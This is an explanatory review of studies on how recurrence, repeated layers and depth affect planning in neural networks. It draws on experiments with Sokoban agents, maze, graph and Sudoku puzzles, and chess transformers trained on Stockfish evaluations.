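Extra boxes make a level harder because there are more routes to work out and the boxes get in each other's way. A network that processes all squares in parallel can work on the additional routes without more layers, but avoiding conflicts probably takes further rounds of computation in which one route affects another. It therefore makes sense that extra boxes would reduce DRC(1,1)'s performance more than DRC(3,3)'s. But DRC(3,3) also has three times the memory per square, which could help it represent seven boxes separately, so the test doesn't show that serial computation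 was responsible for the difference.

### Extra time before the first move

The thinking-time test avoids most of these confounds because it varies serial computation while keeping the network's weights and width the same. Guez's group tested five trained DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. The extra time raised the share of levels solved by about 5%. A non-convolutional LSTM gained nothing, so carrying a state and running for longer isn't enough to produce the improvement.

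Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same gain in their own DRC(3,3), 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. Six steps add 54 layer applications before the first move, six times the usual number. The gain shows that some failures come from too little computation, but the agent still fails most of the levels it couldn't solve without the extra steps.

On levels that DRC(3,3) solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without extra time put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which often made the level unsolvable. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. Both results fit the idea that the network uses the extra time to look further ahead. However, the number of thinking steps a level needed had little relation to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine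 to solve it, so the network doesn't seem to work like A*.

DRC(1,1) also benefits from waiting, so a single recurrent layer running once per move is enough for this sign of planning. However, the levels on which it needed more thinking steps did not have longer solutions, which Taufeeque's group interpret as a sign that it has less capacity for planning. Both agents get the same number of thinking steps, but DRC(1,1) does less serial computation in each one. Waiting six steps adds only six layer applications for DRC(1,1), so some of the difference may reflect how little extra computation it could do.

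Most of the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps, when the agent was still far from its best. With further training, the benefit grew slightly on hard levels before levelling off, but slowly shrank on medium levels. One possible reason is that trained agents sometimes walk in circles to gain time, which makes forced waiting less necessary. The size of the benefit is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent plans, because an agent that already takes the time it needs will gain little from being given more.

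The ResNet can't take this test at all. Without a carried state, it computes the same thing each time it receives the same board.

### The replication at 2 billion steps

Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the ResNet for about 2 billion steps on unfiltered levels, with five runs of each. They tuned the training settings on both DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, which reduces the worry that the original comparison favoured the DRC. The table follows the one run of each that they chose to study in detail:

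| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The unfiltered results closely match the 2019 figures. The medium scores are lower than the 91.5% that Guez's group reported, but their agent had trained on medium levels and this one had not.

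By the end, the two networks differed by only 14 levels out of 1,000 on the unfiltered test, but DRC(3,3) still led by 17 points on medium levels. This suggests that recurrence may matter most when a level requires planning.

The intermediate results make this less clear. The ResNet after a billion steps and DRC(3,3) after 100 million both solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and the ResNet did slightly better on medium levels, 50.0% to 47.9%. When both had reached 97.9% on unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) did better on medium levels, 66.6% to 59.4%. Taufeeque's group compared many more checkpoints and found that ResNets and DRC networks with similar scores on easy levels also had similar scores on harder ones. Most of the ResNet's disadvantage therefore seems to be slower learning, with little if any due to a particular weakness on difficult levels. The ResNet needed between four and ten times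 as much training to reach the same score. It was still improving at 2 billion steps, so its final score may not be the best it could reach.

Other attempts to reproduce DRC(3,3) have been less successful. Anokhin and colleagues cite one from earlier work on an agent called Thinker. That reproduction solved 91.3% of unfiltered levels after 50 million steps. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, it learned considerably more slowly than the original and levelled off at a lower score. Differences of a few points between architectures can therefore come from the training code as easily as from the network.

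Taufeeque's group could not replicate the 2019 learning curve for DRC(1,1). Performance swung widely during training and differed widely between runs, and the group left the problem for later work. They also found that DRC(1,1) did worse on harder levels than its scores on easy ones would predict, which was not true of the ResNet or DRC(3,3). This could mean that one layer application per move is too few for the harder levels, but unstable training could also be the cause. The same doubt affects the 2019 tests of data efficiency and extrapolation, since DRC(1,1) was the small network in both. Guez's runs may have been more stable, but the size of the gap between one recurrent layer and three is less certain than it appears from the original figures.

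## Carrying state between moves against adding layers, at equal compute

Every network in the 2019 DRC ablation carried its state from one move to the next, so it could not show how much the carried state contributes. Anokhin and colleagues trained Sokoban networks that either kept their state between moves or reset it at every move. They varied the number of layers while holding the compute per move roughly constant. The networks that kept their state did best with four layers and nearly as well with two. Those that reset it needed eight or 16 layers and still solved fewer levels.

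### Dividing a fixed budget

Each network has $L$ layers, with $E$ modules side by side in every layer. A module is a ConvLSTM with $d$ channels per square. The network runs once per move, without ticks, so $L$ is its within-step depth. If $C(d)$ is the cost of running one module, the work per move is

$$W \approx L \cdot E \cdot C(d)$$

Anokhin's group set three budgets for $W$ and tried several ways of dividing each one.

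A module reads the encoded board, which has 32 channels (numbers per square), along with a state shared by all modules and its own previous output, which have $d$ channels each. From these it computes three gates and some new content. The compute it needs should therefore be roughly proportional to $d(d+16)$, which fits the configurations in the study. At the small budget, for example, a one-layer network has one module with 128 channels, four with 64 or 12 with 32. By this formula, the medium budget is about four times the small one and the large budget nearly 60 times. The recurrent layers of DRC(3,3) use about as much compute as the small budget allows, so the large-budget networks use far more than any agent in the DRC ablation.

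After each layer, the network sums the modules' outputs and divides by $\sqrt{E}$, which keeps the result on a similar scale however many modules there are. The result becomes the shared state for the next layer or, after the last layer, the input to the output layers. In the recurrent version, the shared state, the modules' outputs and the ConvLSTM memories all carry over to the next move. In the non-recurrent version, the memories are always zero and the first layer receives only the encoded board.

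Anokhin's group trained each configuration three times, for 50 million steps per run. For each budget and depth, they picked the configuration with the highest average training reward and tested it on 1,000 unfiltered levels. This selection slightly favours shallow networks, because there were more ways to build them. At the small budget, the group tried three one-layer configurations but only one with 16 layers.

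### Solve rates with and without carried state

The table gives the average percentage of test levels solved:

| Budget | Carried state | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 3.2 | 30.5 | 59.6 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Medium | No | 3.9 | 39.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 84.1 |
| Large | No | 4.6 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Small | Yes | 86.0 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.0 |
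| Medium | Yes | 93.2 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 88.7 |
| Large | Yes | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 88.6 |

Widening a one-layer network without carried state raises its score by only 1.4 percentage points, even with nearly 60 times the compute. During training, these networks earned a reward of about −9 per level. If the step penalty was 0.1, an agent would earn that by getting two or three boxes onto targets and then running out of time, so the networks may have learned to make greedy pushes but not to finish levels.

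However, the comparison is least equal for these networks. Their only layer receives just the encoded board, so it lacks most of the inputs that the compute budget counts. By the compute formula, they do only a fifth to a ninth of their nominal work. Extra channels also all receive input from the same 3×3 patches.

A single layer without carried state can do much better than this. The memoryless DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used as a filter solved about 95% of easy levels, and its large output layers probably helped a lot. The networks in Anokhin's study average over the squares before choosing a move, which loses most of the layout. The 3% to 5% scores therefore apply to one layer followed by this kind of output, after fairly short training.

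A one-layer network that carries state between moves does better than a 16-layer network that doesn't, at every compute budget. The one-layer network needs 16 moves to make as many layer applications as the 16-layer network makes before each move, but the median solution is about 30 steps long, so it often reaches that number before finishing.

The one-layer agent's lead shrinks from about 13 points at the small budget to three at the large one, and those three may not reflect better planning. In the test, agents always took their most probable move. Sokoban has no randomness, so an agent without carried state that returns to an earlier position will repeat the same moves until time runs out. During training, agents sampled moves from their predicted probabilities, which let them escape such loops. At the large budget, the two networks earned almost the same training reward, 9.5 for one layer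 with state and 9.4 for 16 layers without. At the small budget, the gap was much larger, 7.8 against 5.5, so loops in the test can't explain the advantage there.

Carrying state between moves still helps when each version has its best number of layers. At the small budget, the best network without carried state fails 3.5 times as many levels as the best network with it, and at the large budget more than five times as many. A larger budget doesn't make up for losing the state, at least up to 16 layers.

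Parallel computation also helps once the state carries over between moves. Moving from the small to the large budget raises the one-layer agent from 86.0% to 96.2% and the four-layer agent from 92.7% to 98.7%. At the large budget, a few wide modules did about as well as many narrow ones. One-layer agents earned a reward of 9.5 with four modules of 512 channels and 9.0 with 208 modules of 64. At the small budget, very narrow modules did worse, with a reward of 5.7 for 12 modules of 32 channels against 7.8 for a single module of 128.

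The modules also need to exchange results. Anokhin's group tested this in a two-layer network with eight modules per layer by limiting how many other modules each one could read. Reward fell steadily as they tightened the limit. Several independent small networks would therefore be a poor substitute for one wide network, even with the same total number of channels.

The results are compatible with the theory that some computations need a minimum number of sequential steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that sequential decision problems are inherently serial, so parallel work can't replace their intermediate steps without making some answers wrong. It also acknowledges that this applies to the worst case, and that a parallel method might handle most practical cases or give good enough approximations. The shallow recurrent agents still compute serially because they carry state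 between moves. After 30 moves, a two-layer agent has applied 60 layers in sequence, more than the 16 that a 16-layer network without carried state can apply.

### Distance as an alternative explanation

Without carried state, solve rates rise steeply up to eight layers and then change little. Seven layer applications are enough to connect any two squares in the playable area, and Anokhin's modules lack the DRC's pool-and-inject shortcut. Much of the improvement from one layer to eight could therefore come from letting distant squares affect each other, rather than from looking further ahead. Carried state also lets distant squares affect each other, because information can keep travelling over successive moves.

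Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) help check this explanation in *Looped Actor*. They trained transformers, in which distance matters much less, on the same unfiltered Sokoban levels without carrying state between moves. Even so, an agent that ran a single transformer block once per move did not learn meaningfully. Agents that repeated the block four or eight times did substantially worse than those that repeated it 16 times.

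So distance probably explains only part of why networks without carried state need many layers. These agents seem to need many sequential steps of computation before each move, even when every square connects directly to every other in the network. But the transformer experiments measure success rather than lookahead, and those steps may be useful for other things, such as working out which squares the agent can walk to.

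### Why extra layers hurt the recurrent agents

At every budget, the recurrent agents did worst with 16 layers. If they had no use for the extra layers, their scores should have levelled off rather than fallen. The scores may have fallen because adding layers at a fixed budget leaves each layer with fewer channels or modules.

Extra layers can hurt a recurrent agent even when they don't reduce its width. The four-layer network at the small budget and the 16-layer network at the medium budget both have one 64-channel module per layer. They differ only in the number of layers, and the deeper one uses four times as much compute. The 12 extra layers lower the solve rate from 92.7% to 88.7% when the network carries state between moves, but raise it from 59.6% to 84.1% when it doesn't.

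This points to a training problem, since a 16-layer network should be able to represent roughly anything the 4-layer network can. Training didn't find as good a solution within 50 million steps.

A likely cause is truncated backpropagation through time, which sends the training signal back through earlier moves. The limit was 20 moves, as in the DRC's training. In a 16-layer agent, the signal may have to pass back through 320 layer applications, compared with 80 in a four-layer agent, and it tends to fade or become unstable over such long chains. A 16-layer network without carried state avoids this problem because the signal crosses only 16 layers.

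Anokhin's group acknowledge that optimisation may contribute to the effect, but note that networks built from similar blocks without carried state kept improving as they got deeper, so depth alone didn't prevent training in their set-up. Training also seems to have been less reliable in some deeper agents. At the medium budget, the standard deviation of the solve rate across runs was 3.8 points for eight recurrent layers and 0.7 for four. The paper lists one learning rate for Sokoban, 0.0004, and a rate that suits a shallow recurrent network may be too high for a deep one.

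Longer training might remove the disadvantage. The nine-layer DRC(9,1) overcame a slow start in a run of a billion steps, 20 times as many as in this study. The evidence that two to four layers are enough for strong play on unfiltered levels is therefore much stronger than the evidence that further layers are useless or harmful.

### A control without ConvLSTM memory

A ConvLSTM is designed to keep a memory, so setting that memory to zero could handicap the network for reasons unrelated to planning. For instance, the gate that controls how much old memory to keep would have no effect. To address this, Anokhin's group repeated the experiment with ConvGLU, a simpler module that has no memory of its own. It computes two sets of numbers with convolutions and uses one to scale the other. The recurrent version differs from the non-recurrent one only by a feedback connection that supplies the final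 representation from the previous move.

Anokhin's group found a similar pattern with ConvGLU at the small and medium budgets. With the feedback connection, performance stopped improving at fewer layers, and extra parallel modules helped in both versions. The advantage of carried state therefore doesn't depend on the ConvLSTM's special memory. The group ran the ConvGLU experiment only on Sokoban and reported rewards rather than solve rates, so it supports the direction of the main result more than its size.

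### Plans that fill in over several moves

If shallow agents spread their computation over several moves, their plans should be less complete than those of deeper agents at the start of a level and then catch up. Anokhin's group tested this on four recurrent agents from the large budget, all with 256-channel modules. The agents had one, two, four or eight layers, and the deeper ones had fewer modules per layer.

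The group used Bush and colleagues' method, training probes to predict whether the agent would visit each square and, if so, which way it would move from there. Each probe took a 3×3 patch of the network's final representation as input. The group set the probes' thresholds so that about 93% of the predicted directions were correct, then measured recall, the share of the agent's actual future route that the probes identified.

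The four-layer agent started with higher recall than the two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. The eight-layer agent also started with higher recall than the one-layer agent. That gap narrowed but did not close completely, although these two agents also had similar solve rates.

This is the most direct evidence in the study that carried state lets an agent put off some of its planning. It also fits Bush and colleagues' finding that the single-layer DRC(1,9) kept improving its plan over five thinking steps (45 ticks).

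The probes don't show that the agents rely on these plans. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a DRC(3,3) agent's activations to change the plan that similar probes decode. The agent's behaviour changed to match in 49% of cases on average when they edited the predicted directions of boxes, but in only 7% when they edited the predicted directions of the agent itself, which is the kind of information Anokhin's probes decode. The agent's route may largely follow from its plan for the boxes, so a probe for box directions would have been a stronger test.

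Anokhin's group also compared the four agents only on the 906 levels that all of them solved. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes any levels that a shallow agent lost because its plan wasn't ready in time. Those levels would show how much postponing the plan hurts performance.

### Time to think before the first push

Sokoban often lets an agent delay planning, because walking doesn't move the boxes and the agent usually has to walk before its first important push. The DRC(3,3) agent that Taufeeque's group studied took more than six steps on average to get the first box onto a target. In six moves, a two-layer agent makes 12 layer applications.

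A trained agent can also gain time to think by walking in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. When they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. During the cycles, the accuracy of the agent's plan for the boxes improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes.

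Other agents were trained with the option to wait instead of moving, at a lower penalty. They waited more often as the penalty for waiting fell, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same. Most of the circling therefore seems to be a way to gain time, and only a small part accidental.

Recurrent agents can increase their total computation by taking extra moves, such as circling, so matching compute per move doesn't remove this advantage. A network that carries no state between moves gains nothing by circling. The step penalty discourages extra moves but doesn't rule them out. If shallow recurrent agents depend on them, they should circle more than deep ones, which would be easy to check in Anokhin's agents.

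### Problems that need an answer at once

Anokhin and colleagues found a similar effect in language modelling, where successive words belong to the same problem, as successive moves do in Sokoban. A two-layer recurrent transformer predicted web text about as well as a 16-layer non-recurrent one, the best they tested at the same small compute budget.

In a chess puzzle, by contrast, the network is given one position and must choose one move. It has no earlier computation to reuse and can't make a harmless move to gain time for more, so all its lookahead has to fit into the layers it runs in that single step.

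*Looped Actor* describes a Sokoban agent that applies the same transformer block up to 16 times before each move and stops when its move probabilities settle. Rusch and colleagues compared it with a stack of 16 different blocks, which has 16 times as many parameters but needs the same training compute as the looped agent at its maximum number of repetitions. The looped agent's success rate was about twice as high.

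This differs from the DRC ablation, where nine different layers did as well as three layers run three times. The difference may be partly because Rusch's stack carries no state between moves. Each of its layers contributes only once to a decision, whereas a DRC layer gets some repetition by running again on the next move, even with one tick per move. But the two studies also used different architectures and training methods, so this is only a guess.

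In levels it solved, the looped agent repeated the block more often when more pushes remained, from about six times with one push left to more than ten times with 19. Probes found the optimal next push with 50% accuracy after one repetition and 75% after 16. For the sixteenth push ahead, accuracy rose only from 27% to 30%, so the extra computation within a move mainly improved the agent's nearest decisions.

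Repeating a block also helps outside Sokoban. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested an architecture that can vary its computation without changing its number of parameters. More computation improved its performance across 31 tasks. The architecture also generalised better to longer tasks than standard feedforward networks, and than residual networks with up to five times as many parameters.

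None of these Sokoban experiments varies both carried state and the repetition of layers at equal compute. The DRC ablation changed how often layers repeat within a move, but always with carried state. The agents in *Looped Actor* repeat layers but carry nothing forward, and Anokhin's group switched carried state on and off without repeating layers within a move. Rusch's group also reset the state of their comparison agent, DRC(3,3), so its lower score doesn't show how the looped agent would compare with an ordinary DRC. A two-layer agent with carried state might gain a lot from a few ticks before its first push but very little from later ones, since it would usually have caught up by then.

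## Mazes, graphs and chess puzzles solved with fixed or repeatable layers

In Sokoban, changing a network's layers also changes how well it explores, and so which levels it can learn from. Supervised puzzles avoid this because the network receives the correct answer to every training problem. Researchers can also set how many layers it applies before answering. In supervised experiments, networks that repeat their layers solved mazes far larger than any they had trained on, just by running for longer. Extra repetitions helped much less with chess puzzles.

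### From small mazes to larger ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares. Each network receives a picture of a maze and must mark every square on the route from start to goal. A single wrong pixel counts as a failure. One version of the network stacks four-layer blocks that each have their own weights, while the other repeats a single block, much as a DRC agent runs several ticks on one observation.

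The stacked network and the repeated block both solved more than 97% of unseen 9×9 mazes, but the repeated block did better on 13×13 mazes. At a depth of 44 layers, it solved 29.7% of them, against 22.5% for the stacked network. Running the block more times than in training, which a stacked network's fixed layers don't allow, brought a larger gain. A network trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the 13×13 mazes with 20 repetitions and more than 70% with 25.

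When trained directly on the larger 13×13 mazes, however, both versions solved more than 97% of new ones. Stacked layers can therefore learn to solve either size, but what they learn from small mazes carries over less well to larger ones.

Some of the difficulty came from each layer's limited reach across the image. Spreading out the entries of each filter (dilation) extended that reach without adding weights. At 36 layers, this raised the repeated network's score on 13×13 mazes from 23.0% to 50.5%, and the stacked network's from 17.7% to 26.5%.

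Stacking more layers doesn't seem to close the gap between stacked networks and those that repeat a block. In a simpler task, networks had to work out at each point in a string of bits whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, stacked networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers got at most 53% of 40-bit strings right. Networks with a repeated block got more than 90% right on longer strings when they ran for extra repetitions.

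### Making thousands of repetitions work

Early networks of this kind became less accurate if they ran for too long. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking and largely fixed it by changing the network's input and training.

The earlier networks received the maze only at the start, so if one repetition lost or distorted a detail, later ones could not recover it. Bansal's group supplied the maze again at every repetition. If $x$ is the maze, $\phi_k$ the activations after $k$ repetitions and $r$ the repeated block, the update becomes

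$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1},\, x])$$

where the square brackets mean that the block receives both together.

A network that always trains with 30 repetitions can also learn steps that work only at a particular point in the run. To prevent this, the group ran the network for a random number of repetitions $n$, cut off the training signal there, and trained it to produce the solution after a random number $k$ of further repetitions. They added this "progressive" loss to the ordinary loss after 30 repetitions:

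$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{30} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{n+k}, \qquad n + k \le 30$$

The network learns to improve a half-finished solution, however long it has already run. The best maze networks used a weight $\alpha$ of only 0.01.

All the networks in the table trained on 9×9 mazes, and the figures are average percentages solved:

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
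| Stacked layers | 38.2 | 0 |
| Repeated block | 85.6 | 0 |
| Repeated block, progressive loss | 86.1 | 0 |
| Repeated block, maze supplied each time | 99.9 | 82.7 |
| Repeated block, both changes | 99.9 | 97.3 |

Supplying the maze each time the layers repeated accounted for most of the improvement. The progressive loss mainly reduced variation in the results, from 15.1 points to 0.7 on 59×59 mazes.

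The best networks needed about 1,000 repetitions for the 59×59 mazes, more than 30 times as many as in training. With 2,000 repetitions, they solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. They also solved an 801×801 maze after applying about 100,000 layers.

The group also replaced a network's activations after 50 repetitions with those from a different maze. Networks with both changes still solved the correct 13×13 maze every time, whereas networks that received the maze only at the start never did. The repeated block seems to keep using the input maze to correct its answer.

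In a preliminary test, the group penalised errors more heavily later in the run. Networks trained this way solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but no 59×59 mazes, so success on larger mazes depends on details of the training as well as on the architecture.

### Filling dead ends

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bansal's maze network behaves much like dead-end filling. This simple method fills in squares that have only one open neighbour, except the start and goal, until no such squares are left. If the maze has no loops, only the route from start to goal remains.

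Dead-end filling suits a repeated convolution because each square needs information only about its neighbours, and longer dead ends take more rounds. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. This included mazes with loops, where the method gives the wrong answer because a loop contains no dead ends to fill.

Dead-end filling takes many serial steps and produces a complete route, but it never generates and compares several routes. A network can therefore benefit from thousands of layer applications without searching.

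Knutson and colleagues confirmed that the network handles larger mazes, and with 3,000 repetitions it solved all 100 of their 99×99 mazes. But in all of its training mazes, the start was a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more repetitions did not help. Dead-end filling would solve these mazes, so the network has learned only an approximation of that algorithm.

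Accuracy also fell sharply on mazes with loops, and running past 30 repetitions did not improve it. Adding even a few loops to the training mazes raised overall accuracy a lot, but the retrained networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes. Dead-end filling no longer gives the right answer on such training data, and the group could not identify the method the retrained networks used instead. *DART* (2026) attributes failures on harder problems to the imbalance between valid and invalid solutions, and tries to correct this through training without changing the recurrent architecture.

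Bansal and colleagues' networks stayed accurate over long runs. The team thought this was because the activations settled into a stable state, but in Knutson's tests they usually ended up alternating between two states while the answer stayed correct. A related network from other researchers always settled, but it solved fewer of the largest mazes.

### Extra repetitions on chess puzzles

The chess experiments used puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates their difficulty by how often players of different strengths solve them. The networks trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles. They received a position and had to mark the squares where the best move starts and ends.

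Bansal and colleagues report that their best repeated network solved 82.7% of the next 100,000 puzzles in order of difficulty, compared with 61.2% for stacked layers of similar depth. This is weaker evidence that repetition helps with harder positions than it looks, because the repeated network was already ahead, by 94% to 83%, on new puzzles as easy as those in training. With mazes, there was no such gap until the problems got larger. Reusing one block therefore seems to help a network learn chess patterns, as well as allowing it to run for longer.

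The extra running time itself added little. The best network peaked after 57 repetitions, but one trained without the progressive loss reached 82.1% after only 29. On much harder puzzles, the repeated networks seemed to stop improving with further repetitions.

Thirty repetitions apply about 150 layers, and seven are enough to connect any two squares on the board, so these networks may not have needed more serial computation. Harder puzzles may contain tactics missing from the easy ones, and repeating layers more often can't supply a pattern the network hasn't learned. Schwarzschild and colleagues also caution that Lichess ratings may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs, since people can find a short combination hard if it is unusual.

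Training was also less reliable here. About half of the chess networks failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training puzzles, and Bansal's group left such networks out of the averages. But the stacked networks averaged 96.9% on training puzzles, so their average must include at least some that missed the threshold. The 21-point gap may therefore partly reflect how well each kind of network trained.

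In one example from the 2021 study, the network gave every square the same score after one repetition. By the fifteenth, it gave weight to several destinations for a rook and to a check by the queen. In later repetitions, the network settled on the rook and then on where to move it. This resembles a choice between candidate moves, but the outputs cover only the first move, so we can't tell from them whether the network had worked out any of the moves that follow.

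### Searching a graph in one pass

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find paths through graphs of one-way links without cycles. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the network outputs the next point on a path to the goal. Like a chess policy network, it must choose this step in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A problem's difficulty is the number of steps the network must look ahead to identify the right branch. This is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because the network can also find the answer by ruling out the alternatives.

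Training data made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, the answer usually depends on only one or two steps, and a six-layer network trained on such graphs did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. The group then generated graphs in which every number of steps from one to 20 was equally likely, and removed features that would let a network guess the answer. The same architecture, trained on these graphs, solved almost every problem on graphs with up to 41 points.

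To find out how it did so, they changed individual attention weights and inputs and traced which changes affected the answer. Each point's activations store a set of points that it can reach. If $R_\ell(v)$ is that set for point $v$ after layer $\ell$, the next layer picks a point $u$ in the set and adds everything that $u$ can reach:

$$R_{\ell+1}(v) = R_\ell(v) \cup R_\ell(u), \qquad u \in R_\ell(v)$$

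The network does this for all points at once. The method is close to the doubling construction from complexity theory, except that the network learned it through training.

At best, the sets double in size at every layer, so six layers could cover 64 points, but a trained network may reach much less far. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because it had more layers than it needed and nothing in training rewarded using each one fully. A network trained on problems requiring up to 12 steps could solve those requiring 13 or 14, but none that were longer.

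With eight layers, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, even after 236 million examples per run. Eight layers could cover 256 points if each layer doubled the number covered, so a lack of layers probably didn't cause the failures. A shortage of data can't explain them either, because the group generated new examples throughout training.

On graphs with up to 31 points, wider networks reached an early plateau sooner but did not learn the full solution any faster. The researchers conclude that larger transformers will not learn to search reliably with standard training. However, their comparison increased width, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of adding layers. They suggest repeated layers as a possible remedy but did not test them.

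Letting the network write out its search one step at a time made the task easier, and three layers were enough to learn it at every graph size tested. Training still became harder as the graphs grew.

Learning may have been easier for the maze networks partly because of their training signal. A maze solution gives feedback on every square of the route, whereas the graph network gets feedback only on whether its next step was right. It has to learn to track which points can reach which others without direct feedback on that tracking.

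### Tiny networks repeated many times

More recent work applies very small networks many times to puzzles with few training examples. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, has only two layers. It keeps a current answer $y$ and a set of working activations $z$. Given a puzzle $x$, it updates the working activations six times and then the answer once:

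$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

The network goes through this cycle three times per attempt, for a total of 42 layer applications. It then starts another attempt from the previous answer and activations, for up to 16 attempts in total. During training, it receives the correct answer after each attempt.

On a set of difficult mazes, the model solved 85%, compared with 75% for its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has about four times as many parameters. The two models differ in too many ways for this to isolate the effect of repetition. A direct comparison of layers and repeats comes from Sudoku, with 1,000 training puzzles:

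| Version | Layers | Layer applications per attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 42 | 87.4% |
| More layers, fewer repeats | 4 | 48 | 79.5% |
| Fewer repeats | 2 | 12 | 73.7% |
| Training signal through the last steps only | 2 | 42 | 56.5% |

At similar depth, two layers repeated more often did better than four layers repeated less often. But in the DRC ablation, nine different layers did about as well as three layers run three times. The amount of data may explain the difference, because a network with extra weights overfits 1,000 Sudokus more easily than 900,000 Sokoban levels. How the training signal travels back through the repeats mattered even more than how many there were.

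According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the ARC Prize Foundation tested the older model on its benchmark of abstract grid puzzles and found that repetition within an attempt raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Making several attempts, each with its own correction during training, raised it from 19% to 39%. The older model sent the training signal back through only the last two of its six steps, so it may never have learned to use the earlier ones well, which may partly explain the small gain from repetition.

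According to the survey in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), several later designs train the activations to settle into a stable state. Knutson's maze results suggest that a network can reach the right answer without settling, although settling could still make training easier.

### From correct answers to reward

All of these networks learned from correct answers. Their success shows that training can find a procedure that solves longer problems when the network repeats its layers more times. A Sokoban agent has no correct answers to learn from, so it may not find a comparable procedure even if its architecture allows one.

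The DRC has something like both of Bansal's changes. It receives the board again at every tick. Its training signal is also cut off after a limited number of moves, so much of its training starts from a half-finished state, as with the progressive loss. This may be one reason DRC agents benefit from thinking steps and lose only a little accuracy when they get too many.

The looped Sokoban agents of Rusch and colleagues show that reward can also teach a network to use repeated layers. These agents may not have learned anything like dead-end filling, which can find a path through a maze but has no obvious counterpart for deciding which box to push first.

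## How strong chess transformers get without search as they grow

Bansal and colleagues trained their chess networks on 600,000 puzzles. Much larger transformers have since learned from hundreds of millions of positions, and the best of them play blitz without search at the level of very strong humans. They get stronger as they grow, but extra layers seem to account for only a small part of the gain. Their strength is weak evidence of lookahead because a program that looks ahead produced their training targets.

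### Learning from Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion examples, each with the estimated chance of winning after a particular move.

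The network receives a position $s$ and one legal move $a$, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. If $z$ is the winning chance, the agent plays the move with the highest expected value:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}[z \mid s, a]$$

To choose a move, the agent runs the network once for every legal move, or about 30 times in an average position. This is part of what a search does, but the agent looks only one move ahead and relies on the network to evaluate what would follow. A policy network needs only a single pass to choose among all the moves.

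Ruoss's group also trained a small network to predict Stockfish's best move. With equal amounts of data, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the version trained to evaluate moves. (A player rated $d$ Elo points above an opponent is expected to score a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the available points, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 81% for a lead of 250.) They suspect that most of this gap comes from the training target, since the best move alone carries much less information than Stockfish's evaluation of every move.

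### Width, layers and data

The three main DeepMind models happen to separate width from depth:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tournament Elo | Elo against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |

Quadrupling the width added 234 points in the tournament, while doubling the number of layers added 40. This comparison somewhat favors width, because widening the network multiplied its parameters by 15 and adding layers only doubled them. Per doubling of parameters, width added about 60 points and depth about 40, and part of that difference may be due to the diminishing returns that are usual as networks get stronger.

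The gain from the extra layers may also be less certain than the table suggests. *CHSM8* (2026) reports new ratings for the same models, based on games against Stockfish: 2584 for the 136-million-parameter model, 2505 for the 270-million one and 2403 for the smallest. But two of the three other networks tested in that paper scored worse against the 270-million model than against the 136-million one, so it is unclear which of the two is stronger.

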